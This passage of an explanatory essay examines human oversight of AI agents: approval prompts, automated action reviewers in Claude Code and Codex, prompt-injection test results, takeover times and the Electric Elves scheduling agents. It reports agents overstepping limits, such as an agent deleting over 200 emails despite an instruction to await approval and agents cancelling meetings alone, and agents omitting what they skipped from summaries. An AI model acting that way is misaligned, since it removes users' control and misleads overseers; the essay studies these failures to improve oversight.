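These participants may have done better than Anthropic's testers because the prompts described each action in plain language and there were at most 18 of them. The first group spent about eight seconds on each prompt. At that speed and catch rate, a prompt before each invitation would save about 21 seconds and be well worth showing. A product team could find out which catch rate is closer to that of its own users by occasionally showing them an invitation with an obviously wrong time and counting how many people stop it. The product would never send these test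 invitations, even if a user approved them.

Not every approval in Yan's experiment was a mistake, because users can authorise an extra action by approving it. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, presumably because they didn't mind. Only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions still came back to them, and they stopped only about 40 per cent of the oversteps. Some of this group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. It still suggests that letting people write their own rules doesn't help much if most of those rules just postpone the decision.

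People also miss mistakes when they have more time to look. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the supplied checks didn't detect. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 79 per cent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they found the fault as on tasks where they missed it.

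A visible failure seems to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants found a hidden fault 12 times out of 24 when it came in the task immediately after one where the checks had failed, but once in 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those numbers are small, although the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty.

A clearer display may not be enough either. One user study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

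Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61 per cent. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70 per cent against 43 per cent). The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents.

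### Letting a second model review

If people approve almost everything, approval prompts interrupt them without protecting them much. Supporters of automated review conclude that the agent should act by default, a second model should check risky actions, and the product should involve the person only when that model blocks something.

Claude Code's version is called auto mode. Anthropic describes how it handles an action:

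1. Actions that only read or search go ahead without review. So do edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later in the project's version history.
2. The reviewer makes a quick decision on most other actions and leans towards blocking them.
3. If the quick decision is to block, the reviewer considers the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.
4. If the answer is still to block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

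The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A reviewer for the scheduling assistant could allow a search for free hours but block a message to a client the user never mentioned. The assistant could then save the message as a draft.

Claude Code returns to manual approval if the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. Isolated mistakes by the reviewer should rarely cause this. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the reviewer blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. At that rate, if mistakes are independent, the chance of it blocking three harmless actions in a row is about one in 16 million. A return to manual approval is therefore more likely to mean that the agent keeps attempting something it shouldn't, or that the reviewer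 has misunderstood the whole task.

This fallback is a problem for the argument because it relies on the same kind of approval that stopped only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. A run of blocks may make the user more alert, as the failed checks did in the programming experiment, but this may soon fade. It would be more useful to show the user everything the reviewer had blocked and ask whether the agent should continue with this approach. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach.

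Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. From version 2.1.283 it is the built-in starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

### Auto-review in Codex

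OpenAI released a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. When Codex asks to go beyond those limits, a separate agent reviews the request. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the feature changes who reviews a request but doesn't change the sandbox's limits.

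Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 needed review. The automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, it would have interrupted the user 720 times.

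The automated reviewer approved 99 per cent of the requests, more than the 97 per cent that Claude Code's users approve. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence of carelessness. The important measure is the share of bad requests that a reviewer refuses. In Trębacz and colleagues' tests on artificial examples of overstepping, the automated reviewer refused 90.3 per cent.

The main difference from Claude Code is that Codex relies more on fixed limits. More than nine in ten actions needed no judgement from a person or a model. This approach is closer to the "tool fencing" that Safin and Balta recommend, and easier to predict.

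Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products against malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the Claude models without a reviewer, so most of their advantage came from the models themselves. OpenAI's reviewer made a larger difference, reducing the success rate from 19.03 per cent to 5.83 per cent. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the comparison.

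### Dangerous commands and unclear permission

The reviewers do much worse when an action looks ordinary but goes beyond what the user wanted. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but details such as its exact scope were not. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) ran the same tasks on Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments but doesn't say that it may delete only the user's own files.

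| Test | Product | Share of bad actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic) | Claude Code | 11% |
| 52 real cases of overstepping (Anthropic) | Claude Code | 17% |
| Artificial cases of overstepping (Trębacz and colleagues) | Codex | 10% |
| Requests with unclear limits (Ji and colleagues) | Claude Code | 81% |
| Requests with unclear limits (Yang and colleagues) | Claude Code | 54% |
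| The same | Qwen Code | 80% |
| The same | Codex | 93% |

The 17 per cent comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A calendar reviewer could make the same mistake by treating "Sort out Thursday" as permission to cancel a client meeting.

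More than a third of the actions in Ji and colleagues' test never reached the reviewer, because Claude Code allows edits inside the project folder without review. That explains part of the 81 per cent, but the reviewer also let through 70.3 per cent of the bad actions it did check. The tasks are deliberately ambiguous, so these rates don't apply to everyday use.

Most of the misses seem to come from a lack of information. In Yang and colleagues' test, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code. Trębacz and colleagues, by contrast, found more powerful models better at judging both risk and the user's intentions. The findings may differ because a better model can interpret a hint more accurately but can't supply a rule that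 nobody has mentioned.

When Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating which items the agent could change, the share of unauthorised actions that reviewers let through fell from 67–92 per cent to 8–26 per cent. The reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. The researchers took the sentences from the answer key, so users would probably write less complete ones.

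This matters for scheduling because most scheduling mistakes look ordinary. Moving the wrong one-to-one meeting looks just like moving the right one, so a reviewer that blocks 89 per cent of clearly dangerous commands might catch few calendar mistakes. Agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of runs in the authorisation tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, which is often enough to be a practical problem. The user can supply the missing rule before the assistant starts, for example by telling it to move only internal meetings that the user organised.

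### What to ask people to approve

A person's attention is therefore best used to set the limits of a task before it starts. For a longer task, they can do this by approving a plan. A plan for rearranging Thursday could list which meetings will move, who will get a message and what won't move, so the user can correct several misunderstandings at once.

There is still little evidence that people catch mistakes in plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. About half could edit the agent's plan before it ran. Editing raised the average quality of one flawed plan from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4 on a five-point scale, but lowered that of three perfect plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Participants also tended to trust flawed plans that seemed plausible.

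That agent used GPT-3.5, a very old model. Current agents write better plans, so users have fewer errors to fix and more chances to make a good plan worse. Users should probably spend their time on what the agent can't know, such as which client to put first when they can't satisfy both. To find out whether people also catch dangerous steps, researchers could insert one unwanted step into a plan, as Anthropic did with commands, and count how many people notice it.

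Actions that the user can't undo still need separate approval when they come up, even if they were in the plan. This is roughly what developers want. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Given the results of its own experiment, that advice makes sense only if people review those changes more carefully than they do when clicking through dozens of prompts a day.

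The approval prompt should therefore describe the consequences of the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. In 80, including some of the same reports, users had let the agent act without asking, which the paper attributes partly to the number of prompts. Before cancelling a client meeting, a scheduling assistant should name the client, show the message and warn that the user can't unsend it. An automated reviewer can check the action first, so that it goes ahead only if both the reviewer and the user approve.

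Asking about everything else could make these important prompts less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less attentive with each request, and finds that sending every action for review can be less safe than sending fewer. The result comes from a simulation rather than a study of people, but it fits the fall from 17 to 5 per cent among Anthropic's testers.

For work that the user can undo, occasional checks can replace a prompt at every step. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents on multi-step tasks and repair the agents' mistakes. People finished 13.54 per cent faster with checks at calculated points during the task than with a single check at the end, and 81 per cent preferred the checks during the task. The experiment didn't test prompts at every step.

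A simplified formula shows how far apart such checks should be. Suppose each check takes time $c$, each step takes time $s$ to redo, and a share $q$ of steps go wrong. If the user checks every $k$ steps, an error means redoing about half of those steps on average. The time spent on checks and repairs, per step, is then:

$$\frac{c}{k} + \frac{q s k}{2}$$

This is lowest when:

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{qs}}$$

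If a check takes 20 seconds, a step takes 20 seconds to redo and 2 per cent of steps go wrong, the assistant should check with the user about every ten steps. If the error rate falls to 0.5 per cent, it should check about every 20 steps. The formula assumes that users notice every error when they check, so moving a check by a few steps is better if that makes errors easier to see. An assistant arranging a day of interviews, for example, could ask for approval once it has a complete draft timetable, in which a double booking or a missing lunch break is obvious, and before it sends any invitations.

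## Whether a person can take control back in time

Checking a draft timetable is useful only if someone can fix the errors found. Suppose the assistant has arranged nine of twelve interviews when the user notices that it has double-booked a room. The user has to stop it, work out what it has already promised to whom, and finish the job. Every position on who should choose the mode, short of full automation, assumes that a person can take over in this way. Most of the evidence on whether people can do this comes from industrial plants, aircraft and cars.

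### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how designers who consider the operators of a plant or cockpit unreliable automate everything they can. This leaves the operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and with the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

The moments when an operator must take over are the hardest, and the ones they have practiced least. A failure often calls for unusual actions, so the person taking over should be more skilled and less busy than average. Someone who has only been monitoring may push the process back and forth past its target, unable to tell whether the plant or their own corrections are causing the problem.

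An operator who has to take over suddenly must also act on very little information. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A sudden takeover leaves no time for that.

Watching the machine more closely is not a realistic solution. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. For example, a scheduling assistant might shorten the breaks between meetings to fit in each new request, and the calendar would look orderly until there were no breaks left.

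Bainbridge argues from other people's studies, and some of the evidence is anecdotal, such as the automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched it to manual. But the central claim is testable, because if Bainbridge is right, people should recover less well from a failure the more the machine has been doing for them.

### Situation awareness

*Situation awareness* means noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. In 1995, Mica Endsley and E. O. Kiris tested whether automation weakens it. People did a navigation task with varying amounts of control, helped by an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. When the system then failed, people took longer to make their own decisions in the conditions where their situation awareness had been low.

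Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively working on the problem to passively following the machine. Willems and Heiney (2002) summarise the result in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*: people who stayed involved in the decisions kept more awareness and were better able to do the task by hand. The same probably applies to calendars. A user who picked Friday at ten will remember that the colleague had already refused Thursday, which a user who only read "moved to Friday" in a notice may never have known.

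In a later experiment, Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people did a simulated control task at various levels of automation. They recovered less well from failures when the system had been carrying out the actions for them. According to Willems and Heiney, recovery was also slower when people had been able to queue up targets well in advance, which suggests that planning far ahead can distract people from what is happening now. Yet awareness was better at some of the higher levels of automation, so good awareness and quick recovery don't always go together.

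In an experiment by Willems and Heiney, 16 professional air traffic controllers handled simulated traffic with no, limited or full decision support. More automation generally lowered their awareness, although on some measures it was lowest with limited support. They also trusted the tool least when traffic was heaviest. People may therefore be most inclined to take control back when they have the least attention to spare.

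### What happens as the machine does more

A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and others combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more within one stage of a task, such as analysing information, or if it also covered a later stage, such as deciding what to do. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by results, then calculated how well the two rankings matched. The scores can range from −1, if results always fell as automation increased, to 1, if they always rose.

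| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| How much work people felt they had | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved routine performance but made failures harder to deal with. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect because a taller tree falls farther.

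The effect was strongest when a machine went from analysing information to choosing the action, as when a scheduling assistant goes from listing the free hours to picking one. In six experiments that made this change, the average scores were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers recommend keeping people at least partly involved in deciding and acting wherever a difficult return to manual control would be a serious problem.

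That advice is plausible, but −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments supplied a figure for performance after a breakdown. The scores also measure how consistently results got worse, not how much. An experiment comparing two systems gets a score of −1 if people did significantly worse with the more automated one, whether they were slower by a second or a minute.

Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the 18 experiments were reasonably chosen, but object that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can deduce from simpler tests. The participants were students in all but four of the experiments, which lends their objection some support. Wickens, one of the researchers on the meta-analysis, defends the trade-off as useful for design in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) and argues that refinements to the model can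 address some of the criticism. For a product team, the direction of the effect is a good enough reason to test what happens when an agent fails, but the team can't use the meta-analysis to predict how bad the result will be.

### Takeover times in cars

The most precise measurements come from studies of automated cars. Some of these cars let the driver do other things until the system reaches its limits and signals them to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover took 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 76 metres. Averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

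| Comparison within the same study | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing else | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic on the road | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Warning by sound or vibration, compared with a visual warning only | 1.41 seconds faster |

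The rows on closed eyes, traffic and warnings each come from five studies or fewer. Practice has a large effect, and most of the studies tested each person more than once, so drivers in many experiments look quicker than they would be in their first real emergency.

The first row shows why speed is a poor target. Drivers with more time use it to check the mirrors and settle into position. In one study, drivers given a 60-second countdown took over after 19.8 seconds on average, well before it ended. A very fast takeover can be a sign of danger, as some studies found that drivers with little time braked or steered hard.

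A driver can also have their hands on the wheel before they understand the road ahead. Several studies count a takeover as complete once the driver has turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake a tenth of the way, even if the driver is swerving towards a lorry they haven't seen. Liang (2025) cites the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues as evidence that more time leads to better takeovers as well as slower ones, but the meta-analysis measured only time. Zhang and colleagues base the claim about quality on an earlier review of eleven studies.

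The 2.72-second average also doesn't show how much warning a car should give, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers and the reported averages leave out drivers who never responded. According to one earlier review that Zhang and colleagues describe, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver. According to another, ten seconds seems adequate.

Cars that handle steering and speed but require the driver to keep watching the road should make takeovers easier, but it is less clear whether drivers do keep watching. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings as mixed, because some studies found that drivers glanced away from the road much more often and others did not.

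### Mode confusion

All of this assumes that people know when they are in control. *Mode confusion* occurs when a person is wrong about who is in control or what the system is set to do. Willems and Heiney explain that people who use complex automation form their own ideas of how it works. When the automation does something they can't account for, they may "correct" a problem that doesn't exist.

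In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. Endsley lists the accident as a possible case of mode confusion, in which the crew set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute instead of an angle of 3.3 degrees. At an approach speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 880 feet per minute, so the mistaken setting would have brought the aircraft down nearly four times as fast. If that is what happened, the autopilot was following the crew's setting, and there was no malfunction for them to react to.

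Software can easily cause the same mistake. If a scheduling assistant's screen looks the same whether it is drafting invitations or sending them, a user who believes it is drafting won't notice anything wrong until a colleague replies. Drawing on work by Enstrom and Rouse, Bainbridge concluded that people need to know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Otherwise, they have the same problems as a human team in which nobody is sure who is responsible for what.

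### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected her main email account to OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that had worked well for weeks on a test inbox where mistakes mattered little. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It instead deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox.

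"I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote of the agent in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). She had to run to the Mac mini, a small desktop computer, to stop it. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry describes the agent as having attempted to delete the emails, a weaker claim than the news reports made.

Yue thought the size of the inbox might explain the failure. As Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains, a long session can reach the limit on how much text a model can work with at once. The agent then compresses the earlier part of the session to make room. If the compressed version leaves out an instruction to wait, the agent carries on without waiting. Yue had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but wasn't sure whether she had missed one.

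One person's account of one incident can't show how often this happens, but it separates problems that the driving studies tend to combine. Yue was an expert, noticed the deletions as they happened, and understood at once what was wrong. She had briefly been mistaken about the mode, thinking the agent was only making suggestions. After that, she lacked only a way to stop the agent from where she was. Unlike a driver's brake pedal, which is always within reach, the control that stops an agent may be in another room.

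The agent's weeks of good behaviour may have made things worse by making the user complacent. That record was also misleading, because a small test inbox might never have filled the agent's memory.

### Pausing an agent and picking up its work

Bainbridge advises that a plant should shut down automatically if shutting down is simple and cheap. If the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator thinks, a person can handle the shutdown. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

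Most office work is closer to the first case. A half-finished timetable stays as it is when an assistant pauses, so the user can take ten minutes to read what the assistant has done. This is a big advantage over driving, so a takeover time of 2.72 seconds has little bearing on most software.

The advantage disappears for actions that are fast and hard to reverse. Suppose an agent makes $r$ harmful changes a minute, the user takes $t_n$ minutes to notice and $t_s$ minutes to reach a control that works. By the time it stops, the agent has made:

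$$r\,(t_n + t_s)$$

An agent that deletes one email a second will delete 120 if its user takes a minute to notice and another to reach the computer. A stop button on the user's phone that works in five seconds would cut that to 65, but only a limit on the agent, such as a pause after ten deletions, would keep the number low. In Bainbridge's terms, bulk deletion needs an automatic response even if everything else the agent does can wait for a person.

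Stopping an agent is easier than taking over its work. After an agent has worked for hours, its user is like a plant operator who has skipped the half hour in the control room spent learning the plant's state before a shift. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's paper to agents that do office work while a human operator monitors them and may step in. The agent's user does have one advantage over the plant operator. A plant's state is spread over hundreds of changing readings, but the user can read much of the agent's work at leisure in files, messages and a log.

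Whether the user should read all that or start again depends on how long it takes. If the agent has taken $n$ actions that matter, the user needs $v$ minutes to understand each one, the rest of the task takes $R$ minutes and redoing everything takes $W$, then picking up the agent's work is quicker when:

$$n v + R < W$$

Suppose the assistant has taken 60 actions to arrange a round of interviews and an hour's work remains. Starting again would take four hours, including apologizing to people it has already invited. If the user needs one minute to understand each action, taking over and finishing the work takes two hours. If each action takes three minutes to understand, taking over takes four hours, as long as starting again. An agent's work can therefore be mostly correct and still save no time for the person who takes over.

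In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they found the agent's hidden fault as on tasks where they missed it. That fits the idea that understanding takes time, but they may also have spent longer because they had something to fix. Zhou and colleagues found that people repairing an agent's mistakes finished sooner when they checked its work along the way than when they checked only at the end, perhaps because they had less to catch up on each time.

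Smyth and colleagues found that agents often don't disclose what they skipped, so it is risky for a user to save time by relying on the agent's own summary when taking over. A summary with such omissions gives the user a false picture of the work, which may be worse than having none because the user has no reason to check.

In the *SWE-chat* sessions, developers often corrected or rejected an agent's work, so people can redirect an agent when they are giving it instructions one at a time. They are much like a driver who has been watching the road. None of these studies tested whether someone could come back and take over after several hours of agent work they hadn't followed.

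### Measuring takeovers from long agent work

A fairly inexpensive experiment could fill this gap. Researchers would give people a task they know well, such as arranging a week of interviews, and have an agent work on it for ten minutes, one hour or eight hours, chosen at random. The agent would then stop at an unannounced point with a fault in its work, such as two candidates booked into the same room at the same time. Half the participants would have written the plan themselves, and half would have accepted the agent's plan. This would test whether making the decisions helps with software, as it seemed to in the navigation experiment.

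Before letting people continue, the researchers would hide the screen and ask questions with definite answers, such as who has already received a new time, which messages are still waiting, and what the agent was about to do next. Researchers already question pilots and air traffic controllers this way to measure situation awareness. The participants would then finish the work.

The researchers should record the time to the first action separately from the time until people can answer the questions correctly, and count the errors in the finished timetable. A user who sends a message after 20 seconds but needs 15 minutes to learn that it contradicts an earlier one has started acting long before understanding the situation.

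Comparing one-hour and eight-hour runs would be more informative if some of the eight-hour runs contained no more actions than the one-hour runs. If people need longer to take control back only when there are more actions, a product can help by letting the agent do less between checks. If they need longer even when the number of actions is the same, they have probably forgotten what they intended, and a shorter log won't help them remember.

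As with driving, the design should allow for slow takeovers, not just average ones. The experiment would need 59 people per condition to estimate how long slow takeovers last. The chance that 59 randomly chosen people all fall among the fastest 95 per cent is $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5 per cent. The slowest of their takeovers therefore gives a time within which, with 95 per cent confidence, at least 95 per cent of similar people would manage the same takeover. Three running times and two kinds of plan make six conditions, so the experiment would need 354 people, about a third as many as Anthropic hired to test its approval prompts.

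## How to pass control in both directions

A person can take over an agent's work more easily if the agent has prepared for the handover, and the agent should also plan for getting no response. Horvitz's thresholds, described earlier, determine when a scheduling assistant should ask its user a question, but they don't account for a slow reply. If the user is on a plane while four colleagues sit in a meeting room waiting to hear whether to start, the assistant has to decide how long to wait for an answer and what to do if none comes.

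### The Electric Elves

Researchers at the University of Southern California ran into this problem in 2000, when they let software agents run part of their own office. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the system, called Electric Elves. Each member of the group had an agent that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for research presentations, order lunch and track the user's location, partly by GPS. Ten people used the system heavily from June to December, and the agents ran day and night.

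The hardest and most common decision was whether a user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew this better than the agent, but nobody wants to be asked about every meeting.

In the first version, each agent learned from its user's past choices what to do and when to ask. If it had learned to ask, it asked once and waited indefinitely. Colleagues turned up for meetings and sat waiting for an answer that never came. The researchers then added a time limit: after five minutes without a reply, the agent acted alone. This helped, but it also led to some dramatic failures:

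- One agent cancelled its user's meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation that the user didn't want to give, again after a time-out.

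An agent that asks because it lacks the answer usually still lacks it five minutes later. The time limit forced the agent to guess, however much harm a wrong guess would do. The agent that kept postponing made delays that were each reasonable alone, but it didn't account for how many more would follow.

### Planning for silence

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single question with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a sequence of steps that the agent plans in advance and follows until somebody makes the decision. A step can give the decision to someone, such as the user or the agent itself. It can also allow more time for the decision by changing the arrangement with other people, such as by postponing the meeting. The old system always asked the user, waited five minutes for an answer, and then acted. A better sequence for an important meeting might be to ask, postpone by 15 minutes, ask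 again, and then act.

To compare sequences, the researchers estimate how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon a reply is likely to come, what waiting costs, and what it costs to buy time. Take the simplest useful sequence, in which the agent asks, waits until time $T$ and then acts. Let $Q_u$ be the value of the user's decision and $Q_a$ the value of the agent's. Let $f(t)$ be the probability density of a reply at time $t$, $S(T)$ the chance that no reply has come by $T$, and $W(t)$ the total cost of waiting until $t$. The expected utility is:

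$$EU(T) = \int_0^T f(t)\,[Q_u - W(t)]\,dt + S(T)\,[Q_a - W(T)]$$

The integral covers replies that arrive in time, and the last term covers the case where the agent acts alone. The best $T$ follows from what one more minute would add. If replies arrive at a rate of $\lambda$ a minute, that minute brings a chance $\lambda$ of getting the user's decision instead of the agent's. The agent should therefore keep waiting as long as:

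$$\lambda\,(Q_u - Q_a) > w$$

where $w$ is the current cost of waiting per minute.

Suppose the user's decision is worth 10, the agent's is worth 7, and replies arrive every ten minutes on average, or 0.1 a minute. Waiting another minute then gains an average of 0.1 × (10 − 7) = 0.3. Before the meeting, each minute of waiting might lose 0.1 because colleagues can't plan their afternoon. Once they are sitting in the room, it might lose 0.5. The agent should wait until the meeting is due to start, then act if the user hasn't replied.

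It could also postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, which keeps the cost of waiting at 0.1 a minute for that time. Each extra minute without a reply is then worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The agent won't necessarily wait all 15 minutes, because a reply may come sooner. The expected wait is:

$$\int_0^{15} e^{-0.1t}\,dt \approx 7.77 \text{ minutes}$$

Postponing is therefore worth 0.2 × 7.77, or about 1.55. The agent should postpone if the inconvenience to everyone else is 1, as it might be for an informal chat, but not if it is 2. Each further postponement of the same meeting annoys people more. If the inconvenience doubled from 1 to 2 the second time, the agent should postpone once and then act.

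The rule also shows why one time limit can't suit every question. Users of Electric Elves took an average of five minutes to answer a message on their office computer and an hour to answer one on the Palm. If the two decisions again differ by 3, a minute's wait is worth 0.6 for someone at their desk and 0.05 for someone with a Palm. If each minute of delay loses 0.1, the agent should wait for the first person and act immediately for the second. But if a wrong decision would offend the division director and the difference is 30, a minute's wait for the person with the Palm is worth 0.5, so the agent should wait for them too.

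According to the model, if each minute of waiting does no more harm than the last and a reply never becomes less likely, an agent that was right to ask should wait forever, because its situation never gets worse.

In practice, an agent can usually learn something from its user's silence. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether its user is at their desk or out with the Palm, and initially thinks both equally likely. After about twelve and a half minutes without a reply, there is a 91 per cent chance that the user is out. The expected benefit of waiting another minute is then less than 0.1, so the agent should stop waiting, even though the penalty for waiting hasn't changed. A product that records how quickly its user answers on each device could set its time limits this way.

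### Choosing the sequence

A real office has too many situations for anyone to work out a sequence for each by hand, so Scerri and colleagues used a *Markov decision process*. This describes a problem as a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward or penalty for each step. A standard algorithm then finds the best action in every state, given what is likely to happen afterwards.

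The Elves represented each meeting with about 2,800 possible states, which combined details such as the time, the user's location, any reply and how often the agent had already postponed. The agent could ask, wait, postpone by various amounts, cancel, or announce whether its user would attend. It received a reward if the meeting took place and a larger one if its user was there. It received penalties for postponing, for keeping people waiting and for contacting the user, with a larger penalty for a phone message than for a window on the office computer. Because the algorithm looked ahead, one long postponement scored better than several short ones.

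The researchers also used their simpler model to estimate the value of different sequences:

| Situation | Act at once | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

In every situation, asking and waiting indefinitely came out far worse than acting at once. The numbers depend on the researchers' estimates and their assumption that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, so the order matters more than the size of the gaps. For a large meeting with an absent user, asking adds nothing because the reply would probably come too late.

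When Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for postponing a meeting, the agent at first asked the user in more situations, then in fewer, which complicates the common advice to ask more as the stakes rise. The agent can safely postpone on its own when the penalty is small and can be confident that it shouldn't when the penalty is very large, so it needs the user mostly in between. Raising the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting had a similar effect, because at some point the agent could no longer wait for the user's answer.

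The new system monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months. About half of users' meetings were postponed or cancelled, and for most users the agent made at least half of those changes on its own. It never repeated the four kinds of failure, and its remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early. This is good evidence that the new method suited that office better than the old one, but weaker evidence about other offices, because the users belonged to the group that built the system and nobody compared it with a carefully tuned simple rule.

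The agents held auctions to choose who would give the next research presentation, and had to decide when to close the bidding. Because the trade-offs hardly changed from week to week, the researchers could replace the whole decision process with three lines of code that waited for the human team leader and then acted. On past auctions, this simple rule closed the bidding within a few hours of when the full method had. A product team should probably start with a rule like that and use a more complex method only if the right sequence of handoffs changes from case to case.

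People also adapted to the agents. Some came to meetings a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting for everyone.

### Letting users rule things out

Users sometimes knew things that the model didn't include, for example that they always answered when in their office. Scerri and colleagues let users add constraints that forbade or required particular actions or situations. Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. Another constraint stopped an agent from acting alone five minutes before a meeting if it had already told the user's colleagues whether the user was coming.

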